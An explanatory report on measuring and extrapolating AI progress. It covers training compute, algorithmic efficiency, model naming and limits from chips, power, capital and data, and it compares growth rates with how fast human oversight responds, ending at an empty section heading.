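# Extrapolating AI progress: how fast effective compute and model generations advance, and whether oversight can keep up

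## Growth rates, generations and effective compute

Extrapolating AI progress means measuring how fast AI systems, or the resources that go into them, have grown and extending that rate into the future. Forecasters use this method because some of these quantities have grown at a fairly steady rate for years. The forecasts matter to governments and companies because safety tests and new laws take time to prepare, and developers keep releasing stronger systems in the meantime.

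Forecasters track computation more closely than any other resource. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

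Outsiders can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of parameters N by the number of training tokens D and then by six (C ≈ 6ND), which is roughly right for most language models. The other is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the speed of a chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, applies both methods to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reports of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 days at a third of their top speed also give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although all the inputs are unofficial.

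Estimates for other models are less precise. The research group Epoch AI grades its own estimates from "high-precision" to "speculative", and its speculative range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is also somewhat unclear what to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, it is not obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

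### Orders of magnitude and growth rates

GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could by then repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month.

Suppose training compute starts at C₀ and grows by the same factor g every year, so that after t years it is C₀ × gᵗ. On an ordinary chart, this curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal ratios (1, 10, 100, 1,000), the height of a point is log C₀ + t × log g, which gives a straight line. Its slope is log g, so the line bends if the growth rate changes.

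The same rate can appear as an annual factor, a doubling time or a tenfold time. To convert, one solves g^(m/12) = 2, or g^(m/12) = 10, for the number of months m:

- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g
- tenfold time in months = 12 / log₁₀ g

Take a factor of five a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, lists for the training compute of frontier language models. The base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.699. The doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or 5.2 months, and the tenfold time is 12 / 0.699, or about 17 months. The dashboard also expresses this as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. (In percentages, a factor of five is a rise of 400%, not 500%.)

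The conversion also helps in judging errors. The range for Claude Opus 4 spans a factor of four, which equals about ten months of progress at fivefold growth a year, even though it looks small on a logarithmic chart.

### Effective compute

Developers can also improve a model without more computation, by finding better designs, training methods or data. The usual way to put a number on such an improvement is to ask how much less training compute the same result now needs. If a result that took 100 units with the methods of a reference date takes 20 today, algorithmic efficiency A has risen from 1 to 5. Effective compute is the product of this gain and actual training compute C:

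E = A × C

On a hypothetical test, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. A new method then cuts the compute needed for any given score to a tenth.

| Training compute | Score, old method | Score, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 | 50 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | 60 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 70 |

On a chart with compute along the bottom and scores up the side, the whole line has moved one order of magnitude to the left. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can now get the old score of 50 with a tenth of that compute, or use all of it and score 60. A score of 60 took 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method, so the developer's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP (A = 10, C = 10²⁵). A smaller improvement, with A = 3, would move the line by about half an order of magnitude and add about 5 points.

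Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies this approach to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The paper estimates that the earlier GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much computation in pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses general text, to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks.

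*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) contains an early calculation of growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The paper describes this calculation as more speculative than the rest of its work, because it applies an efficiency gain from image recognition to systems that played games and processed language.

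Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the idea a formal definition. They assume that better methods make each parameter and each token of data count for more as the years pass:

- effective parameters = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))
- effective data = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Since C ≈ 6ND, effective compute is C × exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the current year, Y₀ is the reference year, and α′ and β′ are rates that the researchers estimate from data. The exponential term, A, equals 1 in the reference year. Annual growth factors therefore multiply, while orders of magnitude per year add. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. This is close to the pace that Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* takes as current.

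The definition simplifies by treating A as one number for every developer and every size of training run. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter discusses experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the terms of the table above, the new line is steeper as well as further left. A therefore depends on C, and part of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs.

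Another difficulty is that reducing the compute needed for an existing ability doesn't necessarily make new ones possible. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can cut the compute needed to match the larger model severalfold without producing any ability beyond it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists both problems among the limits of effective compute but still uses the concept as a workable abstraction. That seems reasonable for comparisons over a few years at similar scales. A figure for effective compute is hard to interpret without a reference date and a scale.

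### Model generations

Companies and journalists more often count progress in generations. A model generation is an advance from one flagship model to another that a developer or forecaster treats as a single step, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it has no fixed size.

In a conversation quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI staff member describes a convention of "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment" in compute. Half a number is then a tenfold increase, because 10 × 10 = 100, and the company's chief system architect spoke of GPT-4.5 as a tenfold jump. Such steps become harder to achieve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 800,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips working for months.

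GPT-5 broke the pattern in August 2025. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, because the company had found that extra post-training (the stage after pre-training, which teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks) brought larger returns on a smaller model.

Later model names are a poor guide to size. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026), a running record of OpenAI's releases, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 as "a new base", the product of a fresh pre-training run. Two months after GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as "a next-generation model" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and used that number for three models of different strength and price. At the start of August 2026, according to a report in The Information that Thompson reproduces, OpenAI had not decided whether to call its upcoming model, Astra, GPT-6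 or something like GPT-5.7. OpenAI released it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman called it a "generational leap", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The label had some basis, since OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run so far. But the choice of name changes how fast progress appears to be. By the release dates in Thompson's list, GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. If OpenAI had called the same model GPT-5.7, the gap after GPT-5 would still be open, and nobody could cite it as a sign of acceleration.

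### Trends, base rates and forecasts

To estimate a trend, an analyst picks a quantity and a range of dates and fits a straight line to the data on a logarithmic chart. The line's slope gives a growth rate, which describes the past and depends on the dates chosen. On Epoch AI's dashboard, for instance, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

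A base rate is how often a gain of a given size occurred over comparable periods or in comparable cases. By Thompson's dates, three of the five steps from GPT-1 to GPT-6 took less than 18 months. That is a base rate of 60%, but the sample is very small and OpenAI chose the names. Ho and colleagues cite a larger set of cases, a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. In that survey, 30–43% of the families improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others stagnated. Anyone who studies only the fields with famous progress will get too high a base rate.

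A forecast needs a reason to think that whatever drove the trend will continue. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extending the trend, Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The Grok-3 figure is an estimate for an existing model, while the projection of over 200 also assumes that spending and chip supply will keep growing for several more years.

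Some trends do last. Hernandez and Brown describe software for a class of optimization problems that doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, though they add that the man who compiled the data ran a company selling such software. They declined to make predictions about their own trends because, they said, a credible forecast would be a substantial project in itself.

### Comparing progress with oversight

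Oversight means people testing, reviewing and regulating AI systems, with the power to stop or change them. Its response time is the time between a change in capability and a binding decision by those in charge, such as a company's refusal to release a model or a regulator's order. For example, Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold.

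Progress is usually given as a growth factor per year and oversight speed as a number of months, so to compare them we have to convert one into the other. The simplest way is to compare the response time with the time a measure of progress takes to grow tenfold, both in months. Equivalently, if the measure grows by a factor of g per year and a response takes R months, it grows by a factor of g^(R/12) before the response arrives. If training compute grows fivefold per year, a decision that takes one year will apply to systems with five times the training compute of those that prompted it, and a decision that takes three years will apply to systems with 125 times as much.

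Here g should be the growth rate of effective compute, because training compute alone would understate the gap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports small-scale experiments in which better algorithms gave the equivalent of up to 3.5 times more compute on the same hardware, and it argues that limits on chips can slow progress without stopping it. Whether oversight can keep up depends on g, on R for each company, testing body and legislature, and on how much more a model can do after effective compute has grown at rate g over R.

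## How fast training compute grows and what could slow it

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the annual rate is fourfold to sixfold, which compounds over five years to about 1,000-fold at the low end and nearly 8,000-fold at the high end. Few technologies have grown this fast. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compares the growth with the peak years of mobile phone adoption (2× a year) and human genome sequencing (3.3× a year).

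Three other rates on Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 help to explain the growth in training compute. The cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. A dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. The chips sold each quarter together have 2.5 times the computing power of those sold in the same quarter a year earlier.

Growth in spending times the improvement in chips should equal growth in compute, and it does: 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute. The close match is partly luck, because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023, and most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave growth of 2.5-fold for cost and 1.3-fold for chips. Together these give only 3.3-fold growth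 in compute, but the same report put it at four- to fivefold.

### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI usually estimates a model's training compute from its parameter count and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and the training time. When a developer has published too little for either method, the staff sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores, as they did for Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP). These estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute produces better scores.

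In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a figure labeled "Confident" should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 30 equals more than two years of growth.

To measure the trend, the researchers fit a line to the logarithm of training compute for models that ranked among the largest when they came out. They refit the line to many random resamples of the data to get the interval. Errors in single models tend to cancel out, but an error common to all the recent secret models would change the line's slope. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on such models are limited after early 2025, so the fivefold rate is better evidence about 2020–2025 than about the past year and a half.

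Cost estimates need still more inputs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) records how long each training run took, which chips it used, how many, and what share of their top speed it achieved, but only for runs where these details were public.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models have probably passed it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The estimate assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together can perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. It also assumes that training runs for three months at 40% of that speed.

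That would be 65 times GPT-4's compute about three years later, or growth of 3.9-fold a year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure for 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028, which is again growth of 3.9-fold a year. These are outsiders' guesses, and they count operations on 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so part of the apparent growth may come from less precise arithmetic.

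### More chips, longer runs, better chips

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, chip speed, run length and the share of top speed achieved, so the growth factors of these quantities also multiply. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, chip speed and run length for frontier models released since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
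|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The three growth rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth that the researchers measured directly in the same set of models. The figures differ because many records lack one of the three numbers. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. The share of their top speed that chips achieved may also have risen, by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and the researchers left it out.

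Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for large language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. For training compute to have grown fivefold a year, the computing power used at any moment must have grown about 3.6-fold a year. If chips became 1.4 times as fast each year, developers also used about 2.5 times as many of them. This breakdown combines two datasets and is approximate.

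Longer training runs will eventually stop contributing to compute growth. A developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks being out of date before it finishes. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier models will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* refers to reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. Without longer runs, developers can keep up fivefold growth only by raising the computing power of each run fivefold.

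### A rising share of the world's chips

If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's installed capacity will soon grow at about the same rate, because each year's sales are much larger than those of earlier years. Training runs whose compute grows fivefold a year must therefore use a rising share of that capacity.

Epoch AI put that share at about 2.5% in September 2025, counting the chips in use during a single frontier run. The share doubles every year (5 / 2.5 = 2) if runs stay the same length, but grows by only 1.43× a year if they keep lengthening by 1.4× a year.

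| Years after September 2025 | Share, runs of constant length | Share, runs 1.4× longer each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 15% |

If run length stays constant, one run would occupy every AI chip in the world after log 40 / log 2 = 5.3 years, at the start of 2031. The right-hand column leaves more slack, but only if runs become five times as long by 2030. Runs that long would exceed the nine-month limit unless today's runs take less than two months.

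The LessWrong estimate of 200,000 H100s for Mythos would be 1.25% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one H100) that Epoch AI estimates were in operation at the end of 2025. How long the chips would last depends more on the growth rate than on this starting share. They would last 7.8 years at fourfold growth and 4.2 years at sixfold growth, while halving the starting share would add just one year.

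No company can use all the world's chips, so the practical limit comes sooner. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that share held and training compute kept doubling on trend, a single training run would need all of OpenAI's chips sometime between late 2027 and spring 2028, leaving none for experiments or customers.

### The laboratories' room to grow

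So far the leading laboratories have avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), this corresponds to a 17-fold rise in computing power over two years, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The DeepMind figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips.

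Together these five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs other companies' language models, recommendation systems and many smaller uses. Laboratories can grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the supply triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply.

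### Capital

To keep the laboratories' compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres annually, even as computing gets cheaper. That spending now rises about 70% a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest data-centre companies spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and will spend over $1 trillion in 2027.

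Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. It also found that the five largest builders were on course to spend more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. They and their customers therefore have to borrow.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counts nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments service the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, partly guarantees $30 billion of the loans, most of which carries 5.75% interest. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion have no guarantee, are repaid after the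 other lenders and receive 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit, which seems right for projects of this size. But companies that profit from selling the equipment backed most of the money, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt them and Anthropic at the same time. We also can't infer much from loans of $50 billion about whether investors would double a trillion dollars of annual spending.

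### Power and construction

The electricity needed for a frontier training run has grown 2.1-fold a year. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest run will need about 10 GW by 2030, more than almost any power station produces. For comparison, all the chips covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, would together draw just over 10 GW. Developers can ease the power constraint by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, or by installing off-grid gas turbines, solar panels and batteries.

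Even where power is available, a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that lead times grow with the scale of investment.

| A laboratory's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
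| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | New chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors facing uncertain returns prefer to see what one step earns before paying for the next, so longer waits slow the whole sequence. By the essay's estimates, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the existing trend suggested. The essay also allows for a smaller delay, and xAI built its first Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days.

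Spending has not slowed since then. The essay assumed that OpenAI's compute investment grew 2.2-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now reports that compute spending is tripling annually at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Data centre plans, however, give some support to the argument. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now is SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the largest due by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. Two more doublings in the 14 months to January 2028 would bring the total to 6 million. Such sites take about two years to build, so most of those that could be finished by then should already be visible.

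### Chips and data

Chip output grew faster in 2023 than it has since. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers are expanding quickly. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The shortage was already visible by then. In June, Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) called capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips, "effectively sold out" and noted surging memory prices. Apollo has a financial interest because its funds led the lending for Anthropic's TPUs, but other figures support its claim. Chip rental prices had risen about 30% during the year, and memory had grown to 63% of the cost of a chip's components. TSMC and its competitors need around two years to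 upgrade a factory substantially and four to five to build one, so they can't respond quickly to a surge in orders.

Training text may also run short. Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. *AI in 2030* estimates that the stock of public human writing is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens, and the largest runs could exhaust it before 2030. Developers can add images, audio and video, which might enlarge the stock tenfold, or train on text written by models. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year.

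The value of such material is uncertain, but it works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and software. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* assumes that a 2028 model would have 4.5 times too little data for its size, and would lose some of the benefit of its extra compute. So a lack of data might not stop training compute from growing, but it could make each increase less useful.

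### Growth to 2030 or a slowdown

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that the existing trend will continue unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise. It finds no such reason in power, chips or data, and projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It identifies investors' willingness to keep paying as the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's 2024 study also considered the delays as chips pass results to one another, which limit how fast any run can go, and judged that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030.

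These conclusions suggest that continued growth at the bottom of the measured interval is technically feasible, but they don't quite support fivefold growth. If training compute grew fourfold a year from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in April 2026, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ by the start of 2030. Fivefold growth would bring it to 5 × 10²⁹, well above what the 2024 study considered feasible.

The newsletter on the laboratories' share of compute gives a more pessimistic forecast for the end of the decade. It argues that the laboratories will use up their room to grow within a few years, and that the industry can't then keep up the pace unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Progress would continue even with flat spending, because companies would add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had. But if training runs grew only as fast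 as chip output, a tenfold increase would take about 30 months, up from 17.

The second view fits better with the share of the world's computing capacity that a single run would need. For the next year or so, the laboratories have money, sites under construction and room to take chips from other users. But fivefold growth until 2030 would require a single run to use about 40% of that capacity by late 2029, unless chip production speeds up well beyond its rate since 2024.

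### Reinforcement learning and running models

The compute figure for a single training run also covers a smaller share of developers' chip use than it once did. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, and the formula C ≈ 6ND doesn't include it. To train R1, a Chinese reasoning model, DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems.

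Most research compute goes into experiments rather than final runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers want to be sure of a method before they commit to a large run, Transformer reported. A company's total compute can therefore rise quickly while its largest run stays the same size or shrinks, as happened with GPT-5.

Developers also need chips to run their finished models, which is called inference. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. According to *AI in 2030*, we might expect a roughly even split because a model trained with ten times as much compute needs only about a tenth as much inference compute for results of the same quality. For example, a company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same results from 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 to 20.

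That suggests inference won't crowd out training in the long run, but a shortage could still do so for a while, because each chip reserved for training costs a developer revenue when paying customers are waiting. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is very uncertain, since it relies on proxies such as Google's token counts. Even so, customers have felt a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours.

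## How much better algorithms add

Effective compute has two factors, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it leaves no records such as chip orders or electricity bills. Researchers infer its growth from how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

The simplest method is to pick a score, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them on a logarithmic chart. The result can depend heavily on the score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute image classifiers needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a gain of 2.9-fold a year. At 88%, close to the best result of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, a gain of nearly 250,000-fold a year. The 88% figure reflects the small number of models near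 that score more than any real advance.

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models, with separate terms for their size, data and release date. This uses more of the evidence, but the result is reliable only if the equation describes the models well.

### The threefold estimate

The best-known figure, about threefold a year, comes from an equation of this kind. Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They measured log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The compute needed to reach a given log-perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2–6×, citing a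 2024 study.

The estimate covers only pre-training and is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the researchers observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Developers also adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter.

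The estimate may also be biased, because the equation ignores differences between developers, who choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can make the estimate too high or too low. In one set of simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when developers with better methods used more data, and at 93% when they used less.

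Whitfill also compares the benefit of extra data in the 2024 equation with its benefit in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same. The exponent on data is about 0.04 in the equation and 0.37 in the experiments. Taken at face value, this gap means the true exponential growth rate is a ninth of the estimate, so progress would be about 1.1-fold a year instead of threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two studies differ in many other ways.

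### Estimates from newer models

More recent work uses benchmarks instead of log-perplexity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × log C + b

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

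Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The same calculation gives 4× a year with the value from Llama 2 and 20× with the value from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1× to 50×. Tracking the most efficient models (those with the highest b), whether or not they were the most capable, gives a central estimate of 9× and a range of 3× to 40×.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development. The paper returns to the simple method of fitting a line at each capability level, using models from 2023 to 2025. The lines have a median of 16-fold a year and a subjectively weighted average of about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

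One of these lines has a slope of 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI illustrates how such numbers arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that one-month change over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Because such outliers can distort an average, the median is the safer figure. Leaving out Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute, lowers the weighted average to 44-fold a year but leaves the median at 16-fold.

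Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of compute on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from the effects of advances that all developers share and advantages particular to one company. Shared advances cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods they compared. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, which implies a reduction of roughly 3.5-fold a year.

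Over the same span, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That growth is much faster than usual, partly because the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. A more typical starting point would shrink the factor, but compute would probably still contribute more than better algorithms.

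| Study | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, by log-perplexity | 3× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI (2025) | Catch-up at fixed benchmark scores | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× | – |

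### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match something a model has already done. Frontier progress is the extra ability that better algorithms give to the strongest models.

Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, while MIRI kept them in.

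A regulator who wants to know how soon a small company could reproduce a dangerous model should count distillation, because the company will use it. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. If it falls 60-fold a year, the same capability would take about 5 × 10²⁰, far less than GPT-3 used. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites this range of 3× to 60×, warns that rules triggered by training compute could eventually become infeasible. But catch-up rates are too high for predicting how strong the best models will be.

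The data from Mertens and colleagues show the same contrast. The smallest training budget that could reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Both figures are much larger than the shared gain of 7.5-fold because they track whichever model needed the smallest budget at the time.

Estimates of progress also depend on the test used. Developers tune their models for popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The newer studies capture some improvements in post-training, such as reasoning, but none covers them fully because developers rarely publish how much compute that stage uses. Epoch AI lists an informal estimate from Anthropic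 of threefold a year for post-training alone, but the company gave no reasoning for it.

### Gains that grow with scale

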